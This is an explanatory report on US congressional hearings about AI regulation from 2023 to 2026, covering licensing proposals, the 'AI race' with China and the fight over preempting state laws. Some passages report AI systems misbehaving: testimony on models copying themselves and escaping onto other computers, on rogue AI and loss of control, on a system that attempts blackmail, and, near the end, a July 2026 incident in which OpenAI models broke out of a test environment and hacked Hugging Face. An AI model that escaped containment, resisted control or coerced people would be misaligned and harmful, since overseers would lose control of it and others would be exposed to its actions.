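Blumenthal opened the May hearing by playing a statement about disinformation and the abuse of personal data in an AI clone of his voice. Software trained on his Senate speeches had generated the voice, and ChatGPT had written the words. He asked what would have happened if the recording had endorsed a Ukrainian surrender instead. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), most of the harms he listed had already happened, such as housing discrimination, harassment of women and fraud by impersonation. His biggest nightmare was the loss of millions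 of jobs.

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said little about extinction. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that he might have had jobs in mind. Altman responded with optimism about jobs. Marcus then pointed out that Altman's worst fear was not unemployment, and that Altman had still not told the senators what it was. Altman replied that the industry could cause significant harm to the world in many ways, but did not describe any of them. His written statement to the subcommittee, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), started from the "tremendous possibilities" of safe AI.

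Altman proposed a new agency that would license any project above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. Developers would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities before release, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers, and independent experts would audit the results. When Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, remarked that nobody needs a licensing scheme to label fake pictures, Altman agreed. He said the licence was for the approach to artificial general intelligence, not for what models could do in 2023. Although he had named election manipulation as one of his greatest concerns, his licensing proposal belongs to the catastrophic-risk frame.

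Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, asked where the threshold would be set. Altman said that computing power was the easiest measure, though the threshold would have to move as algorithms improved. He preferred to define it by what a model can do, such as change people's beliefs or help to create new biological agents. European negotiators faced the same choice that autumn and used both measures.

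Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. Marcus warned, as witnesses in London later did, that regulatory capture could keep out small firms. Altman said he wanted to spare start-ups, researchers and open-source projects from regulation, which would partly address that concern. But a start-up that caught up with OpenAI would then need permission to continue from an agency that might rely on OpenAI for expertise. Altman offered to send recommendations when John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked whether anybody was qualified to run such an agency.

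Marcus, a psychologist and AI entrepreneur who has long criticised systems like ChatGPT, talked mostly about the failures of existing systems. One chatbot had accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a nonexistent Washington Post article. Another seemed to have played a part in somebody's suicide. He expected people to use such systems to produce lies on a scale that would threaten democracy. He thought artificial general intelligence was perhaps 50 years away and called it a matter for later regulation.

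Marcus asked for a safety review before any wide release, like the one the US Food and Drug Administration requires for new medicines, and for an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them. He thought the country probably needed a cabinet-level body, and the world an international one. The comparison with medicines is imperfect, because a drug trial tests one treatment for one illness and a chatbot has no single purpose. Marcus had also signed the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a pause, but he told Hawley that he took it "spiritually, not literally". He did not want to stop research, but he objected to companies giving a product to 100 million people before any outsider had examined it.

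Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, wanted the least. She was worried about bias, misinformation and misuse, and called AI "just a tool". IBM's position was **precision regulation**, meaning rules for particular uses of AI and none for the technology itself. Under this plan Congress would:

- set stricter rules for riskier uses;
- define which uses count as high-risk;
- require companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine;
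- make companies assess the effects of high-risk systems, including bias, before using them.

She said this approach was very consistent with the European Commission's design for the AI Act. It has the weakness Max Tegmark had pointed out in Brussels a year earlier, which Hirono noticed immediately. The same program can write a joke or a fraudulent election message, so it is hard to say in advance which rules should apply to it.

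Precision regulation also suited IBM, which sells AI to other businesses and has no chatbot for the public. Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, compared AI to nuclear power, which requires a licence to build a plant, and was astonished that Montgomery did not want a new agency. But when Cory Booker, a Democrat from New Jersey, asked whether she could imagine a need for one, she answered, "Oh, absolutely."

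Hawley distrusted agencies because, he said, the industries they regulate usually capture them. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. He wanted anyone harmed by generative AI to have a federal right to sue the company. Marcus did not want to rule out litigation but thought it too slow, since a case can take a decade, and Hawley questioned whether it would be slower than Congress.

Lawsuits have advantages over a licence because courts already exist and a company cannot easily capture thousands of plaintiffs. But a court acts only after the harm, and the plaintiff has to prove who caused it. That might work for bad medical advice but would be of little use after an engineered pandemic.

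Hawley's idea, which had not come from a witness, was the first to become a bill. In June he and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. Section 230, part of a 1996 law, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. The bill would have made clear that companies cannot use it as a defence when their own AI produces the harmful content. Blumenthal later said the bill was based on what witnesses had told the subcommittee. Altman had agreed that Section 230 was the wrong framework for AI, but only after Durbin and Graham raised it, and Blumenthal had wanted to abolish the section for about 15 years.

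### July 2023: pathogens and loss of control

Thirteen senators attended the May hearing, and five attended the one in July, when many members were travelling back to Washington. Blumenthal, who had read the witnesses' written statements, now spoke about possible human extinction and systems that resist being switched off. The July transcript, which shares its main title with the May record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), also contains the plan for a law that he set out before anyone testified. The plan included licences for high-risk development, tests by outsiders and legal limits on AI in elections and nuclear warfare.

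The witnesses probably contributed to the change in Blumenthal's view since May, when he had taken a remark about human survival to be about jobs, but other events may have too. The one-sentence statement on extinction had appeared between the two hearings, and four days before the second, seven companies had made safety promises at the White House. Blumenthal also mentioned private conversations with both Altman and Amodei, of which there is no public record.

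Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that bias and misinformation were already here, and that autonomous machines might threaten humanity later. His opening statement focused on a risk he expected in between, the misuse of biology. He explained that making a biological weapon takes some knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, which helps keep people safe. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months and found that AI models could supply some of this knowledge, though incompletely and unreliably. If progress continued, he saw a substantial risk that models would supply all of it within two or three years, allowing many more people to carry out large attacks.

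He gave the senators no figures from the study, so they had to take it largely on trust. Later events fit his forecast but do not confirm it. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model, Claude Opus 4, as a precaution. The company had not proved that the model would help people with basic scientific training make such weapons, but it could no longer rule that out.

Amodei asked for three things: control over the supply of chips and the security of models, mandatory safety tests before release, and public money for the science of testing. The last matters because a test that misses dangerous behaviour gives false comfort. He did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one did the work, as long as it started quickly, ideally before 2025 or 2026. His first request connects national competition and safety regulation, two frames that usually compete. Export controls would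 preserve the American lead, which would give the country "breathing room" to impose strict rules on its own companies.

Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, feared that people would lose control of systems more capable than themselves. He had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now thought it could be a few years or a few decades. The harm could come from people who use AI for bad ends, or from an AI that pursues its goals in ways its makers never intended. He told the senators to watch four things:

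- who has access to a powerful system;
- whether it acts as people intend;
- how capable it is;
- how much it can do in the world, directly or through people.

He recommended licences and audits, spending as much on safety as on making AI more capable, and research into defences against "rogue" AI. He wanted several secure laboratories in allied countries to do this research, partly in case one of the governments stopped being democratic. He estimated that good regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps a hundred times less likely, but he did not explain the estimate in the hearing, and it is hard to see what data could support it.

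Russell had spent a decade on what he called the problem of control. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) asked how people can keep power, forever, over machines that will become more powerful than they are. He traced the problem to the machines' goals. Social media companies trained algorithms to maximize clicks, and the algorithms learned to do so by manipulating people. He said that even the makers of language models don't know what goals the models have, because the models learn by imitating humans and probably pick up human goals.

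Russell supported a national agency, licences and outside tests, but his most distinctive proposal was the recall. If a system broke certain rules, the government would take it off the market until the developer could show that it would never break them again. He cited estimates that investors were putting 10 billion dollars a month into companies trying to build general AI, a rate about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation. He argued that no agency could keep up by inspection alone, but that the threat of a recall would make the companies spend their own money on understanding their products.

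Nobody could have met this standard in 2023, judging by Russell's own statement that the internal workings of language models remained a mystery. His list of forbidden behaviour ran from helping terrorists build biological weapons to defaming real people. Under a strict reading, one invented accusation of the kind Marcus had described would have removed a chatbot from sale indefinitely. Russell accepted this, saying that developers might object that the rules were too hard to follow but that this was no excuse.

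Nobody on the July panel doubted that the danger was real, but in September Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators that uncontrollable general AI was science fiction. Meta, which had just released a powerful model for anyone to download, was not on the July panel, where Bengio suggested that governments stop more such releases. Amodei said they troubled him because a company that runs its own model can change it or cut off a user who abuses it, but can do neither once the model is on other people's computers.

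The senators pursued their own subjects. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked about election fakes and about fraudsters who imitate a grandchild's voice. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, spoke up for Nashville's songwriters. Hawley questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, and described workers in Kenya who had earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour screening violent text for ChatGPT. He also asked how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect the supply of chips, and called for the United States to separate its supply chain from China's. The witnesses were less alarmed about China than he was. Russell thought Americans had slightly overstated the threat from Chinese AI, and Bengio wanted to agree on safety rules with Beijing.

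### Three shared ideas, and what they leave out

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) argues that the technology industry taught senators how to think about AI. She studied all six hearings, about 15 hours of testimony from 21 people, most of them from the industry. She sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then marked passages of one to six lines and grouped them into recurring themes.

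Leach drew on two older theories. The political theorist Steven Lukes wrote about the power to shape what other people take their own interests to be. Langdon Winner, who studies the politics of technology, described a tomato-harvesting machine in California that led to the loss of an estimated 32,000 jobs. Many people dismissed the machine's critics as enemies of progress, so the harm never got a fair hearing. Leach looked for the same pattern in the Senate and found three shared understandings.

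The first is that AI will bring tremendous benefits. In May Altman said that OpenAI hoped to build tools that could one day help with climate change and cancer, but that its current systems could not. In July Blumenthal spoke of "enormously productive uses" such as curing cancer and helping to stop climate change. Leach cites this as an example of senators dropping the witnesses' caveats, but she quotes only the first part of Blumenthal's sentence. He went on to call these uses "potentially productive", which weakens her example.

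Leach has good evidence on inevitability. Dally said the genie was out of the bottle, and Booker had used the same image in May. Blumenthal compared AI development to a gold rush and did not believe anybody would pause it. No senator at either hearing supported the pause Marcus had signed on to, and Marcus himself admitted it was unrealistic.

But she then concludes that Altman and Blumenthal were both unwilling to consider regulation that would slow AI or limit the companies' power. The transcripts contradict this. Altman asked for an agency that could take away a company's licence, and Blumenthal made licensing the centre of his plan. They may not have accepted a strict version of such regulation, but both considered it.

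The third shared idea, "AI nationalism", is that American companies build AI that serves American values and that the country must stay ahead. It largely overlaps with the competition frame. Rijul Gupta, who ran a company that detects deepfakes, warned senators at the April 2024 hearing against copying China's regulations and contrasted them with a "market-driven" American tradition. When Klobuchar spoke of an "American way of putting things in place", she was calling for guardrails so that the United States would not leave the rules to other countries. Leach places the phrase beside Gupta's remarks, as if Klobuchar also wanted a hands-off approach.

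All three themes are in the transcripts, but the study cannot show how common they were. Leach gives no counts and mentions no second reader who checked her coding, and she came to the material firmly critical of the industry. She holds that AI models copy patterns and never learn or understand. Someone who believes this would see a warning about machines escaping human control as mostly another kind of advertising, which may be why she says so little about such warnings. She quotes Russell's estimate that general AI would be worth at least 14 quadrillion dollars, but not his testimony on control, and she never quotes Amodei on biological weapons.

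*Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects the remarks about existential risk from the July hearing. It was planned as a handful of quotations, but it reports that the hearing dealt with the subject "a surprising amount".

Senators did drop caveats, but the clearest example concerns AI's dangers. Blumenthal told the July panel that its witnesses all agreed superhuman AI was not decades away, and perhaps only a couple of years. They had not said that. Bengio replied that it could take a few years but also a couple of decades. Amodei's estimate of two or three years referred to biological weapons, and he expected truly autonomous models to take longer, though perhaps not much longer. Simplification like this can support the catastrophic-risk frame as easily as the opportunity frame, and it can happen without lobbyists.

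### The AI Insight Forums

While the subcommittee met in public, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, was preparing a series of private briefings for the whole Senate. He argued that ordinary hearings, where each member asks about something different for a few minutes, would never produce the right policy on AI in time. With another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, he held nine AI Insight Forums between 13 September and 6 December 2023, with more than 150 guests in total. After a general opening session, the forums covered innovation, jobs, high-impact uses (such as health care), elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, risk, and national security.

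The opening session had 22 guests, among them Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Schumer had also invited the president of the main trade union federation, civil rights leaders and Deborah Raji, a researcher on biased algorithms. More than 60 senators attended. They could hand in written questions but could not question the guests directly. Schumer asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI, and every guest raised a hand. This made headlines, but the senators learned little from it, because Altman's licences, IBM's precision regulation and even a law with hardly any duties would all give the government a role.

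The public and the press could not attend. Hawley, who refused to go, compared the event to a giant cocktail party for big technology companies. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, objected that billionaires were lobbying senators behind closed doors. Schumer defended the format, saying that people speak more frankly without cameras. His office published the guest lists and many of the guests' written statements, so outsiders know more about the forums than about most private briefings. But there is no transcript, so nobody outside the room can check who contradicted whom or whether a senator changed his mind. Unlike witnesses before the Judiciary Committee, the guests did not testify under oath.

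The eighth session, on 6 December, was titled "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". **Alignment** means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Bengio and Russell attended, along with researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects smarter-than-human AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. This time they faced opponents. Andrew Ng, a prominent computer scientist, thought exaggerated talk of extinction would lead to rules that crush open-source software, and Martin Casado came from Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that had warned the House of Lords about a cartel. Judging by its members, this panel was better balanced on catastrophe than the one that testified in July, but the public could watch only the July hearing.

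### The roadmap of May 2024

The four senators published their conclusions on 15 May 2024 as *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. Their most concrete request was for at least 32 billion dollars a year for AI research and development outside defence, as soon as possible. They presented this largely as a way to stay ahead of other countries. On most other subjects, they asked the Senate's committees to consider legislation but did not draft any themselves.

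The roadmap's chapter on risk was headed "Safeguarding Against AI Risks" and no longer mentioned doomsday scenarios in its title. It asked committees to work out when the government should require tests before a model's release. The chapter on national security asked them to define artificial general intelligence, estimate how likely and how dangerous it would be, and then design a policy. Amodei, Altman and Marcus had firmly recommended mandatory tests, as had the Lords committee in London three months earlier, but the roadmap left them as a question for further study. It did not recommend the new agency that Altman, Graham and Russell had wanted.

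Groups that work on present harms were also dissatisfied. Several, including the AI Now Institute and Accountable Tech, published a "shadow report" arguing that the senators had followed the industry's priorities and left out enforceable protections for the public. The roadmap supported a national privacy law and called for rules against AI systems that score citizens on their behaviour, but the senators gave a spending figure only for innovation.

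### What became of the proposals

Before the forums began, Blumenthal and Hawley released a one-page framework for a law on 8 September 2023 that reflected many of the witnesses' requests. An independent body would license and audit companies that develop advanced general-purpose models or use AI in high-risk situations. People harmed by AI could sue. Companies would have to tell users when they were dealing with a machine and publish information about serious failures. Smith, Microsoft's president, supported licensing at the hearing four days later.

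This is the closest match between testimony and a legislative plan in the series. The framework combines the agency that Blumenthal favoured in May with Hawley's preferred remedy, the courts. But the senators did not turn the licensing scheme into a bill during that Congress, which ended in January 2025. Other proposals went further, but none became law.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Outcome by January 2025 |
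|---|---|---|
| Digital Platform Commission Act: a new federal commission for online platforms | Michael Bennet, Peter Welch | Introduced only |
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | Introduced only; Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass it without a recorded vote |
| Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act: licences for the largest platforms | Warren, Graham | Introduced only |
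| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act: duties for high-impact uses | John Thune, Klobuchar | Approved in committee; no vote in the full Senate |
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act: a ban on deceptive fakes of candidates | Klobuchar, Hawley | Approved in committee; no vote in the full Senate |
| DEFIANCE Act: a right to sue over sexual deepfakes | Durbin, Graham | Passed the Senate; no vote in the House |
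| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act: federal review of models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks | Mitt Romney, Jack Reed | Introduced only, in December 2024 |

The bills that advanced dealt with particular uses or victims. Thune's was the closest to what Montgomery had asked for, and the DEFIANCE Act gave victims the kind of right Hawley had wanted, but only for one kind of harm. The proposals for a new regulator did not reach a committee vote. Welch and Graham had argued for a new regulator at the May hearing. Welch had already sponsored his commission in the previous Congress, so the witnesses strengthened a case he was already making.

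The licence failed for several reasons. Republicans controlled the House, and one objection from Cruz stopped even the narrow bill on Section 230. The Commerce Committee, where Cruz was the senior Republican, also had a strong claim to jurisdiction over AI, so the Judiciary subcommittee could not have settled the matter alone. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 removed some of the urgency by requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. By that spring Altman, too, was telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

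At the inquiry's last hearing, in September 2024, witnesses with less to gain repeated the warnings. Saunders, who had left OpenAI, thought general AI could arrive in as little as three years and said the company was not ready for it. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told senators that outsiders underestimate how seriously the companies take the goal of building it. Both wanted protection for employees who report dangers. In September 2025, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill that would require companies to submit their most advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy.

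## The US Congress, 2025–2026: hearings about winning a race

On 8 May 2025, two years after asking another Senate panel for a licensing agency, Sam Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee about how to beat China (official transcript, *Winning the AI Race*, 2025). Republicans now controlled both chambers, and Ted Cruz, who had blocked the bill on Section 230, chaired the committee.

Four executives testified. Besides Altman, they were Lisa Su of AMD, which designs AI chips, Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out data centres full of such chips, and Brad Smith of Microsoft, which does business with the other three companies. No witness came from a university, a union or a consumer group.

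Cruz opened with a choice between the "light touch" that Congress had used for the internet in the 1990s and Europe's approach. He said that the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993 and that America's is now more than 50 per cent larger, mostly because of technology and shale gas. He added that European companies receive only 6 per cent of global funding for AI start-ups. He objected even to voluntary guidance on testing, which he called "a wolf in sheep's clothing".

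His historical argument is weaker than it sounds, because exchange rates and faster population growth account for part of the gap between the economies. Cruz also cited a ten-year ban on internet taxes from 1998 as a model for dealing with the states. The original ban was for three years, though Congress later extended it. It covered only taxes, so states could still enforce their consumer protection laws online.

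### What the companies asked for

Altman's requests had changed a great deal since 2023:

| Subject | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval | A new agency should license the most capable projects | A heavy-handed system of prior approval would be "disastrous" |
| Safety tests | The law should require them before release | Outside testers matter, and OpenAI already uses them |
| Standards | The government should set them | Industry should work them out first, and the government may then adopt them |
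| Main request to Congress | The licensing agency | More electricity, data centres and chip factories, and one light federal framework |

In his written statement, Altman said OpenAI was confident that artificial general intelligence would arrive during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. He had wanted licences for this technology in 2023, but he no longer asked for them.

Altman gave a reason for his change in position when Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether the industry could regulate itself. He said no, "some policy is good", but he had become more afraid of rules going too far as he learned how the world works. He may have had other reasons. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users and a 500-billion-dollar plan for data centres, so a delayed permit would cost it far more than in 2023. The chairman had also just said that many in the industry had "foolishly"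 supported audits and testing. Testimony alone doesn't show whether Altman had changed his mind or was adjusting to a different audience.

Smith had also changed his position. He supported licensing in September 2023 but now warned that approval requirements, including those of the states, would slow innovation. His position was more mixed than Altman's, though. At the end of the hearing he said that the federal government should lead on product safety and pre-release reviews, which implies that such reviews would still take place. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the session a notable shift in posture for some industry leaders.

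### The argument in three steps

Most of the speakers relied on the same reasoning:

1. China is close behind the United States, and the country that leads in AI will shape the world's economy and its balance of military power.
2. Rules slow American companies down.
3. So rules help China, and Congress should keep federal rules light and stop the states from adding their own.

Nobody at the hearing disputed that China was close. Altman said the American lead was "not a huge amount of time". Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, estimated it at two to six months for language models and perhaps a couple of years for chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed Washington in January with a cheap model that rivalled American ones. Altman called DeepSeek "not a huge deal", while Su and Smith thought it was more significant than that but not a shock.

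The witnesses agreed less about what the race was for. Smith thought the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopts, since 78 per cent of people live outside China and the United States. He wrote that other countries will use American AI only if they trust it. On this view, rules that make American products more trustworthy could help America win. Schatz said that "we need to understand what we are racing for", and his answer was American values.

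The evidence for the second step was mostly about building permits. Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, asked each witness to say in five words or fewer what the government should do. They mentioned electricians, education, supply chains and faster building. None mentioned state AI laws. Smith gave the most precise figures of the day, for a real delay that is unrelated to rules on AI: local and state permits for a data centre usually take six to nine months, while a federal wetlands permit often takes 18 to 24.

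When Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, asked about state laws, Altman said that complying with 50 sets of rules would be "quite bad". Intrator feared that a state could restrict the use of an expensive data centre after a company had built it. These were forecasts, and in their oral testimony none of the four witnesses named a state AI law that had already delayed a product. Cruz's example was a California bill on the most powerful models. The state's legislature passed the bill and the governor vetoed it, but Cruz said it had been "overwhelmingly defeated".

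Altman gave an example from Europe, saying that OpenAI's new products often reach the European Union months late because of a long process before release. But the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had not yet begun in May 2025, and the Act does not require a government permit to release such a model. So most of those delays must come from other European laws, such as data protection laws, or from the companies' own caution.

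Two Democrats answered the second step directly. Schatz said he knew of nobody on the committee who was proposing European-style approval, so the alternative to no rules was much milder than Cruz suggested. Edward Markey of Massachusetts said biased software was already making it harder for Black families to get mortgages and for disabled people to get jobs. He wanted companies to remove the bias before selling a product. Altman and Smith agreed that algorithms can discriminate and said their companies test for it.

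The third step fails if rules can also speed companies up or apply to the rival. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, argued that common technical standards had helped the internet grow, and asked whether American companies needed NIST, the government's standards agency, to set them for AI. Su, Intrator and Smith said yes. Altman said they were unnecessary but could help.

Smith also replied that most large American companies now follow European privacy rules at home, because Europe has passed two privacy laws and the United States has never passed a national one. "You cannot be in the game if you do nothing," he told Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. Nobody mentioned that Chinese companies also face rules, including the content rules Beijing has imposed on chatbots since 2023.

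### A race that nobody controls

The House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on 25 June 2025 titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The witnesses were Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist; and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who works for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group.

Clark and Beall accepted that China was a dangerous rival but also warned that people could lose control of AI, a danger Cruz's hearing had hardly touched. Clark asked for tighter controls on chip exports and for federal testing of powerful models. He said nobody would want an AI system that occasionally attempts blackmail designing its own successor. Beall wanted America to compete hard with China commercially and militarily, but to talk to Beijing about avoiding a race to build superintelligence, which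 he thought could end with neither country in control.

This changes the third step of the argument. If the main danger is a system that escapes its makers, a rule that slows both countries is a gain, and one that slows only America may still be worthwhile. Chip controls can serve both frames, as Amodei had argued in 2023. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said that no company, American or Chinese, should release such AI before people know it is safe, and that he was working on a bill.

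### Factories, hospitals and banks

In 2026 some committees spent more time on what AI could do for ordinary businesses. A Senate Commerce subcommittee met on 3 March for a hearing called "Less Hype, More Help". As described in Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat*, three of the four witnesses came from companies:

- Brittany Ng of Siemens said that industrial AI had halved the time machines stand idle and made quality checks 99.99 per cent accurate. She asked lawmakers to treat it separately from consumer AI.
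- Demetri Giannikopoulos of Rad AI, which makes software for radiologists, said that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable an estimated 800,000 Americans a year.
- Damion Shelton, a co-founder of Agility Robotics, warned that Chinese humanoid robots have security flaws and send data to remote servers.
- Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said that the government had missed its own 2019 goal of doubling funds for AI research.

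Speakers mainly framed AI as an opportunity, though the subcommittee's chair, Ted Budd of North Carolina, opened by warning that China could spread AI through its economy quickly. Ng's request resembles IBM's 2023 proposal for precision regulation, which suits factory software better than chatbots. Her figures came from a company that sells such systems. Muro did not dispute the benefits but thought public money and regional research centres would have to help produce them.

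On 11 June the Senate Banking Committee again took up the AI race. The hearing notice, *AI and the American Dream* (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), lists as witnesses Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (a trade association), David Feith of the Hudson Institute, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, told them that no contest matters more to America's future than beating China in AI. Quaggin (2026) reports in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* that lawmakers and witnesses said the next chapter of innovation must be written in America.

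Myers West questioned whether the industry's success was the same as the country's. According to the AI Now Institute's summary of her testimony, she described the risks that AI companies pose to the economy and the public, whether or not investment in them is a bubble. The committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, had complained beforehand that key witnesses were missing, including administration officials. According to Legis1, she had invited Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, but he refused to come.

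### The ban on state AI laws

The main bill to come out of the race argument dealt with preemption, a federal rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had recommended it at a House subcommittee hearing on DeepSeek on 8 April 2025. The fifth of his eight steps for beating China was a national framework to override or suspend state proposals. At the end of the May hearing, Cruz asked his four witnesses whether they would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state laws or some other form of preemption. Altman did not know what a ten-year learning period meant, but he liked the idea of one light federal approach. The others broadly agreed.

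Three days later, House Republicans published budget legislation that would bar states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. The House almost certainly began drafting it before the Senate hearing, so Cruz's witnesses were endorsing an existing plan. When Thierer testified again, on 21 May, he said that American companies could get squeezed between Brussels and Sacramento, California's capital, and he counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills across the country in four months. Amba Kak of AI Now, another witness, opposed the ban. The House passed the budget bill the next morning, 215 to 214.

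Senate rules let a budget bill pass with a simple majority, but each part of it must mainly concern federal money. Cruz therefore rewrote the ban as a condition for states that wanted a share of new broadband funds. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had spoken up for Nashville's songwriters in 2023, objected because her state had a law against copying artists' voices with AI. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for such laws and for child safety, but she withdrew her support a day later. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment to remove the ban, and Cruz voted for it.

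The White House and Republican leaders kept trying:

| Date | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Republican leaders looked for another bill that could carry the ban | Congress passed its annual defence bill without it |
| December 2025 | Trump signed an executive order that set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court, and asked for a proposed federal law | States kept their laws unless a court ruled otherwise |
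| June 2026 | Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft House bill with a three-year ban | House Democrats rejected it within hours |

Quinlan (2025) reported the November attempt in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. The executive order was a weaker tool than a statute because a president cannot repeal state laws, so the government has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move of this kind since the order and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

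The 269-page draft of June 2026 would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Unions and consumer groups opposed the freeze. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

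In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills introduced in the two chambers by September. None had replaced the state laws by early December. After Democratic gains in the November elections, Athena Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to survive but thought a federal standard had become possible.

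### Why the race argument did not carry the ban

The 99–1 vote overstates the defeat. Many of the senators who voted to remove the ban, including Cruz, still wanted to preempt state AI laws and voted against the ban only after the compromise had collapsed. The vote shows that this version lacked a majority, but it is weak evidence of how many senators believed the US was in an AI race.

The House had also written a ban on nearly all state AI laws, when the race argument could justify overriding only a few laws on the most powerful models. A state law against cloning a singer's voice, or one that protects children from chatbots, does not help a Chinese laboratory catch up. Senators knew the people such laws protect, whereas the harm to American competitiveness was a prediction. Cruz accepted rules where the victims were easy to identify. With Amy Klobuchar he had sponsored the Take It Down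 Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, six weeks before the Senate rejected the ban.

State officials also opposed the ban, including 17 Republican governors and 40 attorneys general from both parties. Supporting it could therefore put Republican senators at odds with allies in their own states. Cantwell objected in January 2026 that Congress could not tell states "to stand down from protecting their kids".

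The ban was also weak because the House bill put nothing in place of the state laws, although Altman had asked for one federal framework. This explains part of the failure in 2025, but the 2026 draft included federal duties and still met resistance. A bill outside the budget process usually needs 60 of the 100 Senate votes, so preemption requires support from Democrats, who want stronger federal rules than most Republicans will accept.

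### What the race did support

Congress dropped the ban from the budget law but kept other measures that fit the aim of winning the race. The law raised the tax credit for building chip factories from 25 to 35 per cent and gave the Department of Energy 150 million dollars for AI models, with further money for military AI. In the May hearing, Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican, complained that American investors were financing Chinese AI companies. The defence law of December 2025 restricted such investment. Sullivan used the hearing to press a position he had already held for some time, so the idea did not originate there.

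Spending and limits on foreigners are easier to pass than preemption because they don't take power from states or leave American victims unprotected. Bills on chips also had wide support. In January 2026 the House voted 369–22 to extend export controls to Chinese companies that rent advanced American chips over the internet.

People who agree that the United States should win the AI race can disagree about selling chips to China. One side argues that the sales strengthen a rival. The other argues that if American companies refuse to sell, Chinese developers will build on Chinese chips and the United States will lose its influence over them. When Cruz put a version of this question to his witnesses in May 2025, all four wanted some restrictions and wider exports to friendly countries. That December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a more powerful chip than any it could legally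 sell there before. At the Banking hearing six months later, Warren and other members asked for a committee vote on a bipartisan bill to keep advanced chips out of China, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026).

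## The US Congress in 2026: warnings of catastrophe

Most AI hearings in this Congress were about beating China, but in 2026 more members began to ask whether the race could end in catastrophe. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had warned senators about losing control of systems that nobody had built yet. Witnesses in autumn 2026 could point to a real incident from July, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share AI software.

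### The April roundtable

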